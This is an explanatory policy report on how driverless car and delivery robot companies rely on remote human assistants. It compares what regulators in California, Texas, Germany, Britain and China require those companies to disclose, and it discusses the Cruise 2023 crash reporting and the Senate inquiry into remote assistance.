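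Neolix says in a statement in Zhitong Finance's *For the first time in the unmanned delivery vehicle industry* that it runs a remote operations centre around the clock. It says that when a vehicle behaves abnormally, remote staff respond at once, front-line staff within 5 minutes, and a safety officer reaches the scene within 15. If the system detects a serious risk, it guides the van to park at the roadside. Neolix does not say whether remote staff steer the vans or only advise them, how many vans each person covers, or how often people take over. At its current mileage, one takeover every 100 kilometres would mean 10,000 takeovers a day, and one every 10,000 kilometres would mean 100 a day.

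The company also claims no deaths or serious injuries in 200 million kilometres. Even if that record is complete, it is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5 such cases per 100 million kilometres. Neolix has promised to publish an annual safety report with accident data "when conditions are ripe".

### Robots per supervisor

The next table sets out what the companies or the works above report. A dash means that they give no figure.

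| Company | Fleet | Who may drive remotely | Vehicles per supervisor | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | Over 3,000 (2026) | Remote operators | — | "99%+", basis unexplained |
| Serve | Over 2,000 (end of 2025) | Supervisors and contractors | "Multiple" | — |
| Coco | Hundreds (undated) | Remote pilots, at least before Coco 2 | Undisclosed, according to Robotics Press' *Coco Robotics* | "Full autonomy" for Coco 2, without a percentage |
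| Neolix | Over 27,000 (August 2026) | Unclear | — | — |

The only ratios of operators to delivery robots are second-hand. *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, an online essay, cites researchers who interviewed people in the industry and found that a typical company has one operator for about every three robots. The most advanced fleets may have about one for every seven. Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty in February 2026, or perhaps 26 counting only active cars. If the estimates are roughly right, a pavement robot gets several times as much human attention as a robotaxi, which is far more dangerous. This is probably because a robotaxi company has to make its cars competent before they can carry anybody, while a delivery robot company can start with a person at the controls.

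The estimates also fit poorly with a claim that the robots operate autonomously 99% of the time. Seven robots that each needed a person 1% of the time would keep one operator busy for only 7% of a shift. Either operators spend most of their time watching robots that don't need help, or the percentage measures something else, or the estimates don't apply to Starship.

Serve had 380 employees at the end of 2025, 49% of them in operations, or about one operations employee for every 11 robots. These figures do not give the number of robots per remote pilot, because operations staff also include people who collect and repair robots, and the outsourced pilots are not employees.

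### What the rules require

According to Serve Robotics, delivery robots are allowed on most American pavements by default, and more than 25 states and some cities have passed rules that explicitly permit them. Serve presents these rules to investors mainly as permission to operate, and it lists the loss of a city permit or pilot programme as a business risk. The reporting duty it describes is to its commercial partners, which require prompt notice of any material safety incident. This gives delivery platforms information that people on the pavement may never see.

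Beijing's trial rules for driverless delivery vehicles are much more specific about supervision. The city treats the vehicles much like bicycles, limits them to 15 km/h, and lets them use the neighbouring motor lane when something blocks the cycle lane. A robotaxi may need a person's approval for a similar manoeuvre. The rules cover vehicles up to 3 metres long, 1.1 metres wide and 1.7 metres high, so they exclude larger vehicles such as the Shenzhen vans, which have 10 cubic metres of cargo space.

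Each company must have a platform for monitoring its vehicles in real time and assisting them remotely. It must also name one driver for every vehicle, who has a driving licence and can control the vehicle on the spot and from a distance. The driver is personally penalised for traffic violations. At one driver per vehicle, a fleet as large as Neolix's would need 27,000 named drivers, but districts may adjust the ratio, and their decision largely determines how much labour a company can save.

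Before a vehicle can make commercial deliveries, the same model must have driven itself for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres in the area, without a traffic violation or a crash for which it was mainly responsible. At the speed limit, 1,000 kilometres takes only 67 hours. A model that averaged one such violation or crash every 330 kilometres or so could still cover that distance without one, so this is a fairly weak test of rare failures. The city's test method for these vehicles requires a record of when the vehicle drove itself, when a person drove it and when its system disengaged, along with video of any remote control.

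Once in service, every vehicle must continuously send the city its position, speed, exterior video and control mode (autonomous, remote or controlled by someone nearby). Officials can therefore calculate what share of the distance and time each fleet drives autonomously, without relying on a company's definition. Every quarter, companies also report the number, type and cause of disengagements.

When a vehicle crashes, fails or changes control mode, it must keep a fuller record from 90 seconds before the event to 30 seconds after it, including any remote commands it received. The company must store this record for at least a year. The record would help investigators reconstruct a remote driver's mistake, but there might be no such record of a mistake like the one in Austin, where the assistant only answered a question. The car stayed in autonomous mode and did not crash, so these rules would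 not have required the fuller record.

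## What American regulators are told

American companies mostly report events, such as a crash, a test driver taking the wheel, or a stranded car that somebody has to fetch. A request for remote help usually doesn't count as one of these events if the car then drives on. California's testing reports and the federal crash reports therefore contain no regular count of requests or answers. Regulators can still ask about a particular case, and California now requires companies to describe their remote assistance before letting them operate without a driver.

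### The end of disengagement reports

For years, companies that tested automated cars in California had to report disengagements annually. A car that asks for remote assistance stays in automated mode, so its requests did not count as disengagements.

Suppose a row of cones confuses a test car once a week. If the test driver takes the wheel for safety each time, the company reports about 50 disengagements a year. If the company then removes the driver and has a remote assistant answer the car's question instead, it reports none, so the problem seems to have gone away even though the car handles cones no better. The reports also covered only testing, so they left out driverless cars in commercial service.

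California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided to replace the reports because of "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". That is a good reason to stop using them to measure safety. But researchers, lacking better data, had also used them to estimate how often cars need human help. Goodall's figure of 397 hours between requests for help came from the old reports, and the new ones do not provide a better figure.

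### What the new reports include

California finalised its new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. The table shows what the California DMV requires of companies that test automated vehicles. The monthly duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect.

| Report | What the company must report | Whether a remote request appears |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, monthly | Each time a test driver takes over because of a malfunction | No |
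| Immobilisations, monthly | Each driverless car stuck in a travel lane until somebody fetches or drives it | Only if remote help did not free the car |
| Hard braking, monthly | Sharp braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | No |
| Mileage, monthly | Miles that each vehicle drove in automated mode | No |
| Crashes | The full federal crash report | Only if the company mentions it |
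| Police notices, within 72 hours | Traffic violations that an officer alleges | Not among the required details |

System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements. A company must report one even if a later simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. The definition refers to a "malfunction", but the listed causes include construction, weather and the actions of other road users, so a company must decide whether difficulty with roadworks counts as a malfunction. The reports cover only cars with a test driver on board, so they exclude a driverless car that requests remote assistance at the same roadworks.

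The immobilisation reports come closer to recording remote help. They cover a driverless car that stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The company must report how long the car stood there, whether anyone tried to move it using remote assistance, and how it left. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stranded within 50 metres.

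This definition doesn't cover a car that gets moving again on a remote assistant's advice, because nobody retrieves or drives it. But the form's options for how the car left include "moved by command issued by the remote assistant", so the California DMV may have intended to include such cars. A company that follows the definition could still leave them out.

Waymo logged 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout. Someone collected the car in only about 4% of them, so the rest would not count as immobilisations, however long the cars blocked the street.

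The definition could also make one company look worse than another even if their cars got stuck equally often. Tesla would have to report an immobilisation if an employee remotely steered a stranded car out of a travel lane, but Waymo could reasonably report nothing if an assistant proposed a path and the car followed it out of the same lane.

The California Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxi services, which the new rules leave unchanged. Its definition of a stop, which Waymo disputes, covers any car that cannot proceed without outside help. Read literally, that includes help from a remote assistant. But Waymo gives the commission the details of its stops in confidence, so the commission may know far more about them than the city whose streets the cars block.

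### When an officer sees a violation

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, for example by driving past a loading school bus as the Waymo car did in Austin. The officer can record the time, the place and the alleged violation, and confirm that the automated system was on. The company must send the notice to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it for priority review.

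The notice would not show that an assistant had told the car the bus signals were off, so the state would have to ask. The California DMV can demand a full description of an incident, including every contributing factor, and can ask the company to identify all other incidents of the same kind. It may act on a report from another agency or a member of the public, or on a video posted online. A company that fails to respond risks losing its permit.

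This is probably the state's best means of finding a wrong answer, because it does not depend on a crash. But it works only if somebody notices the car's behaviour. If a car waits at an empty junction, receives a wrong answer and crosses without meeting anyone, nobody outside the company has a reason to ask about it.

### What a company must explain in advance

A company that wants to test or deploy driverless cars in California must submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The part on remote operations must summarise "triggering conditions, criteria for initiating remote assistance, response times". It must also state the average and maximum latency and describe how the company tested its operations with those delays. Separately, the company must explain how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available.

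The state should therefore learn things that companies have withheld elsewhere, such as latency figures. Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey none, but they would have to give them to the state to operate there without a driver. State officials can also bring in outside experts to review a safety case.

The California DMV requires only a "broad summary" of what triggers a request for remote assistance, not how often each trigger occurs. A company could accurately report that school buses trigger requests without revealing whether this happens once a month or 200 times a week.

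A company can also change what triggers a car's request for help without asking for a new permit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes to a commercial service that need approval in advance, and a change to these triggers is not among them. The list includes new areas, new types of road, different operating hours, new vehicle models, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, and removing a restriction on the conditions in which the cars operate.

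Under this list, Waymo would presumably not need approval to have its cars ask for help less often at dark traffic signals, as it decided to do after the blackout. The state might learn of such a change only when the company next updated its safety case for another reason, or when something went wrong.

The public will see less than the state does. A company submits a second version with the parts it considers confidential blacked out, and must justify the redactions. People may be able to obtain that version under California's public records law. It may leave out the trigger conditions and response times, because companies have called that kind of information trade secrets.

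### Federal crash reports

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order 2021-01, which it last amended in June 2025. The order covers crashes in which the automated driving system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and many of the less serious ones monthly.

If there is no crash, a company does not have to report a remote assistant's mistake. The Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus without hitting anyone, so the order did not require a report. If it had hit a child, Waymo would have had to file one, and the assistant's answer might have appeared in the narrative, which is the company's own description of the crash.

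Zoox wrote to Markey that its crash reports would include any role its remote staff played in a reportable event. Zoox and Waymo both let NHTSA publish their crash narratives in full, which Waymo contrasts with some other companies' practice. This openness is useful, but readers still depend on the company to recognise and report when an assistant's answer contributed to a crash.

California requires companies to send it the same reports they send to NHTSA, and would still require them, under the June 2025 terms, if NHTSA withdrew its order. Test cars must also save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The rule does not mention messages between the car and a remote assistant, whereas Beijing's rules for delivery vehicles require the saved record to include remote commands.

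Zoox has a further federal duty because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and operates under an exemption from NHTSA. Zoox describes this as the first demonstration exemption granted to an American manufacturer, and says it expressly permits remote guidance and carries training and reporting requirements. In its letter to Markey, Zoox did not give the number of requests or explain whether those reports include it.

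### How Cruise reported the crash of October 2023

Requiring companies to report crashes is of limited use if they leave out the most important part. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

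The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is normally how a driverless car makes itself safe, but in this case it further injured someone. Any account that ended when the car first stopped would therefore leave out the worst thing the automated driving system did.

Cruise met state, federal and city officials the next day. The California DMV later said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but had trouble with the internet connection. The staff did not tell the officials about the dragging, and planned to rely on the video to show it.

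According to the law firm, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. That conclusion is somewhat credible because the firm examined internal messages and interviewed employees. But Cruise had chosen the firm, and even by the firm's account, dozens of people did not correct what regulators were told when they could have.

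Cruise's first report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging, although the company knew about it. A faulty connection, which can explain why officials missed part of a video, does not explain an omission from a written report.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In June 2024, the Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In November, it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine in an agreement with federal prosecutors.

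These penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, or roughly $7 million a day, so the penalties equaled about seven hours of losses. The suspension cost Cruise far more because it ended the driverless service in California. A company deciding what to disclose would probably worry more about losing its permit than about a fine of this size.

Under the California DMV's new deployment rules, a company can still lose its permit for giving incorrect or misleading information in an application, a data report or a reply to the state, and the wording covers omissions. The state can also restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officials may be more willing to use these smaller measures when a report is incomplete but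 the case for shutting down a service is weak.

The Cruise case was unusually easy to uncover because a woman was badly injured, there was a video, and another agency had seen it. A company that left a remote assistant's mistake out of a minor crash report would be much less likely to be caught.

### Fourteen questions from the Senate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan. None of the seven companies gave either figure, even after follow-up inquiries, according to his office.

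The companies were also asked to list every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. These answers received less attention but are just as informative. The table summarises the answers to both questions from the companies' letters.

| Company | How often assistants help | Incidents to which assistance contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | "Varies" | Repeated that its specialists only advise |
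| May Mobility | Withheld as confidential and not comparable | Withheld; referred to federal crash reports |
| Motional | Types of help, but no rate | No crashes or near misses |
| Nuro | No figure | No direct answer; no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles |
| Tesla | Did not address the question | Did not address the question |
| Waymo | Withheld as a trade secret | Withheld as confidential |
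| Zoox | No figure | Referred to federal crash reports |

Only Motional answered the second question directly. Aurora's reply does not settle it, because an assistant who only advises can still contribute to a crash. Nuro's reply depends on who was at fault, which is different from whether an assistant made a mistake.

Waymo's refusal came on 17 February, about five weeks after its remote assistant gave the wrong answer in Austin. Senator Markey had asked about near misses, and a car passing a loading school bus arguably qualifies, but Waymo left out the Austin case, the most important known mistake by a remote assistant. The public learned of it two weeks later, when the NTSB published its account.

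Markey also asked how long a human takes to begin dealing with a request. Several companies instead gave the time a signal takes to travel, and Markey's office compared those figures in its report. Only Waymo gave even a rough average for the wait, and no company gave a worst case. In the San Francisco blackout, the wait for a human mattered far more than a signal delay of a few hundred milliseconds.

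### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Waymo argues that disclosing how often its cars request help would show competitors its engineering progress, growth plans and customer service. This argument is most convincing for detailed figures, such as a breakdown by city and hour, which could show a rival where Waymo's cars struggle and how it arranges its staff. A single national rate for the year would reveal much less, and nothing about how Waymo achieved it.

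Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen "materially". This favourable claim about its engineering progress weakens Waymo's case for withholding the underlying numbers. The company also said it could not share the ratio of operators to vehicles, although the same letter gives the two numbers needed to estimate it.

A rule that bound every company would also reduce the competitive harm, because each would see the others' figures. California's disengagement reports worked this way for years, and companies kept testing there. Waymo's concern about foreign competitors is harder to answer, because a Chinese company with no American service would see the figures without disclosing its own.

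May Mobility objects that rates of assistance are not comparable. The history of disengagement reports supports this objection, because figures collected under a poor definition became hard to interpret. Regulators could fix this with a better definition. May Mobility also objects that its own rate changes quickly as its technology improves, but that is a reason to report more often, as California's new rules require for other events.

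Nuro wrote that the details Markey asked for could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy. That is a sensible reason to withhold a network's design or a recording of a passenger, but it is hard to see how an attacker could use the average number of remote assistance requests per thousand miles.

Several companies offered to share more in private. Aurora proposed a confidential briefing, Tesla suggested "appropriate channels", and Waymo objected partly because its letter might be published without legal protection. Confidential reporting would allow a regulator to act, but passengers and other road users would have to trust that the regulator had examined the information. Cities would also still rely on others for information, as San Francisco did when it tried to find out how long cars had blocked its streets.

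Markey's office argues that because the companies make bold claims about safety and autonomy, the public deserves to know how much the cars rely on people. This is a good argument for publishing some measure of human help, but a weaker one for publishing the raw count of sessions, which is a poor guide to whether the cars needed the answers.

Publishing only the raw count of help requests could do harm, because a company could improve its figure by programming its cars to request help less often, even when they need it. The cars would then make more mistakes.

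The companies already have much of the information they would need for reports to regulators. May Mobility, for example, regularly searches a database of remote interactions to assess its agents and find sessions they could have handled better. Agreeing on definitions would probably take more work than collecting the data.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo has offered one outside check, the 2025 audit in which TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the AVSC guideline. TÜV SÜD also examined training and cybersecurity, and checked whether Waymo followed its own safety processes. Waymo believes it is the first company to undergo such an audit.

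Auditors watched Waymo's staff work, which makes it less likely that the staff secretly drive its cars. But an industry group wrote the guideline, and Interiano says that Aurora "led the charge" within that group to define remote assistance. The companies have therefore had a large part in setting the standard an auditor would judge them by. Technical standards often begin this way, and that does not make this one wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to want other measures as well.

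An assistant can also give a wrong answer about a school bus even when the company follows the guideline, as happened at Waymo the following January.

Waymo does not say in its letter who paid for the audit. Waymo presumably paid, since companies usually pay for their own certification. An auditor with a reputation to protect can still be honest under that arrangement, but Waymo would have had a say in what the audit covered. A regulator could have asked for the rate of wrong answers.

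### What a useful report would contain

Markey's questions, California's new forms and NHTSA's requests to Waymo already contain most of the measures that a useful report would need.

Markey's question about sessions would yield more information if companies counted requests for help and answers separately. A report could give the number of each per thousand miles and the share of answers that changed the car's plan. It should also count the approvals a car needed before it could move. Companies would have to report any change in what triggers a request, so that figures from different periods could be compared.

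The next measure is the wait for a human reply, which Markey asked about and California's safety cases must describe. Reports of it need to include the worst case as well as the average. Suppose that in one month a fleet sends 300,000 requests that need an answer, and assistants answer 299,000 of them in 10 seconds. The other 1,000 come during a blackout and wait nine minutes each. The monthly average is still under 12 seconds, so reporting only the average would hide the blackout almost completely.

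California's immobilisation form would cover an evening like the blackout much better if it included every long stop in a travel lane, however the stop ended. The form already has fields for the location, the duration and whether remote assistance tried to help. A two-minute threshold, which Waymo used to count its stops that evening, would avoid arguments about whether each car could have continued by itself. It would also include cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so the company would need to mark those separately.

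A report should also include violations and near misses that followed an assistant's answer, whether or not there was a crash. Markey asked for a version of this. In its inquiry into school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for the time of each request and video of any assistance. If companies had to submit the same details whenever a car broke a traffic law after remote advice, regulators could learn of such problems without waiting for a school district to catch them on camera.

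None of these measures would reveal wrong answers that caused no visible trouble. Waymo and Tesla already review samples of their assistants' work. An independent auditor could do the same with sessions drawn at random. If the auditor checked 1,000 answers and found five wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 0.2% and 1.2%. The sample would have to include enough questions about school buses, red lights and similar hazards, because the error rate could be low overall but much higher where mistakes are most dangerous.

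## What the law requires of remote staff

Staffing rules apply before an incident occurs. They can specify who may assist a vehicle, how many vehicles one person may cover, how quickly that person must respond, and what records the company must keep. California regulates in detail who may assist a vehicle but lets companies decide how many vehicles each person covers. Texas leaves nearly all of these matters to the companies. Chinese guidelines limit the number of taxis per person, and German law requires companies to record the manoeuvres that a person approves.

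### Assistants and drivers in California

Under the rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a remote assistant needs a valid driver's licence and must work for the company or on its behalf. The company has to train and assess each assistant for every type of request that person will answer. It must also keep a current list of the types of request each assistant may answer, with the assistant's licence number and where it was issued. These requirements apply to both tests and commercial services.

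The rules do not specify which country must issue the licence, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines seem to qualify with Philippine licences. Motional has a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, so it could not use them to help cars in California. The licence rule may therefore exclude people who can interpret a camera view well and admit people who have never driven in America.

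Remote drivers must meet stricter conditions. Each needs a state permit and must have held a licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years disqualifies a person. The company must also assess the risk of fatigue and explain how it will reduce that risk. Remote lorry drivers must keep to the same limits on working hours as lorry drivers on the road.

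The section on remote assistants sets no such limits on fatigue or working hours. If Aurora brought its driverless lorries to California, it could keep its assistants on 12-hour shifts. Fatigue is more dangerous from moment to moment in a remote driver, but it can also lead an assistant to make mistakes, such as misreading a school bus.

The state originally planned to monitor assistants more closely. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a marked-up draft from January, contains a requirement that each assistant have a permit and that the company give the state their name and licence details. The adopted rules require this only for remote drivers. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV acknowledges industry complaints that its proposals did not match industry standards for either role, and says it aligned its definitions with J3016. With permits,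 officials could have counted each company's assistants and seen where they were licensed without having to ask.

When a driverless lorry needs a detour, the California DMV forbids remote staff to choose the new route using only a commercial mapping program that ignores which roads are legal for that type of lorry. Regulators rarely specify, as this rule does, what an assistant must check before answering.

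### Thirty seconds for emergency services

California sets response times for calls from police, firefighters and dispatchers. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In its January draft, the California DMV required companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. The draft also required that an officer beside the car be able to reach such a person just as quickly through a two-way voice device.

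This requirement addresses a failure during the San Francisco blackout, when dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and waited well over an hour in total. If Waymo had answered each call within 30 seconds, they would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes.

The draft also gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet away from an area after officials send an emergency message. The company only has to send the instruction within that time, and a car stuck behind other cars may take much longer to leave.

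No similar time limit applies when a car signals for help. The company chooses its own response times and number of assistants, but it must describe the response times and explain how it decides the number. A dispatcher calling about a stopped car could therefore reach a person in 30 seconds, while the car waits several minutes for an answer about the junction ahead.

The person who answers an emergency call must also have some control over the car. The adopted California DMV text lists the ability to immobilise the car, follow first responders' instructions, let an official move a car that has an override system, "or" make the car move as an official directs. The January draft shows both "and" and "or" before the last item, apparently because the department replaced "and" with "or". Read literally, the final wording might allow an assistant who can only immobilise the car, which would not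 help a fire engine trapped behind it. Officials may well interpret the rule more strictly.

The January draft also requires a company testing driverless cars to have a system that continuously monitors each vehicle's status and connection. This may be why Waymo tells riders that it monitors all its cars.

### What Texas requires

Texas began enforcing its new law on 28 May 2026. A company now needs authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. According to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a guide from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the authorisation is free and does not expire. The applicant acknowledges in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, reach a minimal risk condition after a failure and meet several other conditions. The applicant does not have to describe how its remote assistance works.

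The main staffing duty concerns emergencies. The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Automated Motor Vehicle Operation; Offense* requires a plan that tells emergency services how to contact a "fleet support specialist" who is available while the vehicle operates. It doesn't specify how quickly the specialist must answer, how many vehicles each specialist may cover or what qualifications they need. Operating commercially without the plan or the authorisation is an offence, and each day is a separate offence.

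The City of Austin asked the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) whether the law covers a vehicle that someone drives remotely. The department replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that a "human driver" under Texas law is a person in the vehicle, so a remote operator does not count. A company such as Tesla therefore cannot avoid needing authorisation by having someone steer from an office. But neither the application requirements nor the statute's section on commercial operation includes a licence or training requirement for remote operators.

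Austin also asked for round-the-clock emergency contacts and clear rules on which data companies must share with cities. Dallas wanted applicants to submit their crash history. The department answered that the legislature had not given it the power to require these things. It was probably right, but cities with hundreds of driverless cars must therefore rely on the companies' cooperation for much of what they want to know.

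The threshold for suspending or restricting a company is also high. TxDMV acts when a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, and it first gives the company a chance to correct the problem. A car that passes a loading school bus might meet that threshold, but a street full of cars waiting for remote staff to respond probably would not.

If a vehicle commits a traffic violation while its automated driving system is engaged, police can still cite the company that holds the authorisation. If an assistant's wrong answer again sent a car past a school bus, the company would be cited even though a person made the mistake. This gives the company a reason to prevent such mistakes, but the citation would not show that an assistant was involved.

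An automated vehicle in Texas must have a recording device. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) explains that officials must be able to retrieve information from the device after a collision or traffic incident. The handout does not mention requests for help or the answers to them.

### California's proposed ratio

Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, would have gone much further than the California DMV's rules. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, one version required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, and these staff had to work in the United States and hold a California licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the licence had to be of the class needed to drive the same vehicle from inside.

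A ratio of one person to three vehicles would have required Waymo to have 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, about 14 times the 70 it had. If the rule counted only cars in service, and 60% of the fleet was on the road, Waymo would still have needed 600. It could not have counted its assistants in the Philippines toward either total.

Lawmakers appear to have dropped or softened some of this. GovBuddy's *SB 1246*, a digest of what seems to be a later version, describes a duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. The location rule it describes covers remote drivers but doesn't mention assistants, so under that wording Waymo could keep its assistants abroad.

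The effect of the capacity rule would depend on how officials define the maximum. Companies would have to do little if it means the number of sessions their current staff can handle, but a great deal if it means the number of cars that might need help at once in an emergency. Communications capacity also differs from staff availability, since a car with an excellent connection can still wait in a queue.

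Local governments also supported the bill because existing law does not require companies to send anyone to the scene of a crash or obstruction, according to Conklin (2026), who wrote *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* for a lobby of California cities. Hiring more remote assistants would not help when a car can no longer drive and someone at the scene has to remove it.

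The legislature passed SB 1246 and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to an announcement from Senator Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The announcement came before the governor's decision, so it does not show whether the bill became law. New California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the DMV's rules would probably still be in force in December 2026 even if Newsom had signed the bill.

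### Federal proposals

Senator Markey announced on 31 March 2026 that he was working on a federal bill about remote assistance. According to his office (Senator Markey's office, 2026), the bill would set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the latency of their connection, and would require companies to report on their operations. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices.

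The announcement was a promise to introduce a bill soon and placed no duty on any company. If Congress does not pass such a bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The topics Markey listed follow his investigation closely, but they omit two that matter more to traffic: a limit on how long a car may wait for remote staff, and a requirement for extra staff in an emergency. Either would have done more than a latency limit to shorten the queue in the San Francisco blackout. The reporting requirement could be the most useful part if it covered answered requests and their effect on the vehicle.

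### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve certain manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but an implementing ordinance requires them to have technical qualifications.

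When a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, the law requires it to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre, and supply the data that the supervisor needs to judge it. For example, a vehicle stuck behind a broken-down lorry might propose crossing a solid line. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if it appears safe. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must remain in a safe state.

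American companies say their vehicles do much the same, but German law requires the vehicle to refuse. Refusal would still do little when a remote assistant gives the vehicle wrong information, as happened in Austin.

Section 1g of the Act requires the vehicle's keeper, normally the operating company, to store the number and times of approvals of alternative manoeuvres. This record comes closest to the figure American companies withhold. The keeper must also store the vehicle's position, network conditions such as latency, and any commands or information sent to the vehicle from outside. It must store the data when the supervisor intervenes and in accidents, near-accidents and some other disruptions. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data.

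These approvals are more informative than a raw count of requests because they cover only cases in which a vehicle needed a person's permission. An official who also had the mileage could calculate how far a fleet drives between approvals. A fleet that covered 100,000 kilometres with 500 approvals would average one every 200 kilometres.

The count of approvals omits refusals and may omit answers to factual questions. In a case like the one in Austin, the stored record of outside commands and information should still include the assistant's "No", even if the count does not. The law does not require companies to publish the count or the record, so German passengers may know no more than American ones.

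The table compares Germany with the two American states.

| Question | California | Texas | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may assist? | A licensed driver with training for each type of request | The authorisation rules set no qualifications | A supervisor with technical qualifications |
| How many vehicles per person? | The company decides and explains its method | No limit | No fixed number |
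| How fast must a person respond? | 30 seconds for emergency services; no limit for the car's requests | A specialist must be available, but no time is set | Prompt action, with no general limit in seconds |
| What must the company record about remote help? | Who is certified for which requests | The authorisation rules require no log of requests | Number and times of approvals, and information sent to the vehicle |

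### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of licensed operator for journeys in which nobody on board is responsible for the driving. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. It could therefore fail in its duty by missing a problem the vehicle did not report, even if it answered every request for help.

The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to regulations, including any on qualifications, staff numbers or response times. In June 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, the operator's licence is not yet a tested model for other countries. The Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold safety information from them, so managers responsible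 for an omission like Cruise's would face serious legal risk.

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff instead of a person on board, in designated areas and with the city's consent. Companies must have at least one remote staff member for every three taxis. Vehicles must also save at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident or system failure, including any remote commands.

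If all of Baidu's 1,000 or so vehicles in Wuhan were in service, a ratio of one remote worker to three vehicles would require more than 330 people on duty. That many should be able to handle almost any surge of questions, but they could not help cars that had lost their connection, which may have happened in Wuhan.

### Fixed ratios or performance standards

Supporters of a staff-to-vehicle ratio want to stop companies from employing too few assistants for their fleets. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Senator Cortese's office, promised that SB 1246 would end "the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". Waymo's assistants do not monitor particular cars, but the concern about understaffing is reasonable after the blackout.

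A ratio is easy to check because an inspector can count the people on duty and the cars in service without access to the company's software or an agreed definition of a request. It also means people are already available when an emergency starts. In the earlier model of the blackout, 400 cars overwhelmed 20 assistants. With one assistant for every three cars, there would be 133 assistants, and fewer than 40 would be busy at any moment.

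On ordinary days, most of those people would have nothing to do. Cruise's cars spent 2–4% of their time in remote assistance, so three cars would keep one assistant busy for 6–12% of a shift. If assistants earn as much per hour as taxi drivers, the company would pay a third of a driver's wage per car, compared with about 2% at Waymo's ratio. So much idle time could also make the assistants less alert.

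In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, objects that a staffing ratio does not account for how many requests cars make per hour, trip or mile. This objection is sound. A fleet that needs help once a day would have to employ as many people as a fleet of the same size that needs it every ten minutes, so a company that improved its cars would save nothing on staff. The foundation also points out that the bill applied the same ratio to assistants and remote drivers. One assistant for three cars is generous, but one remote driver could not steer three cars at once.

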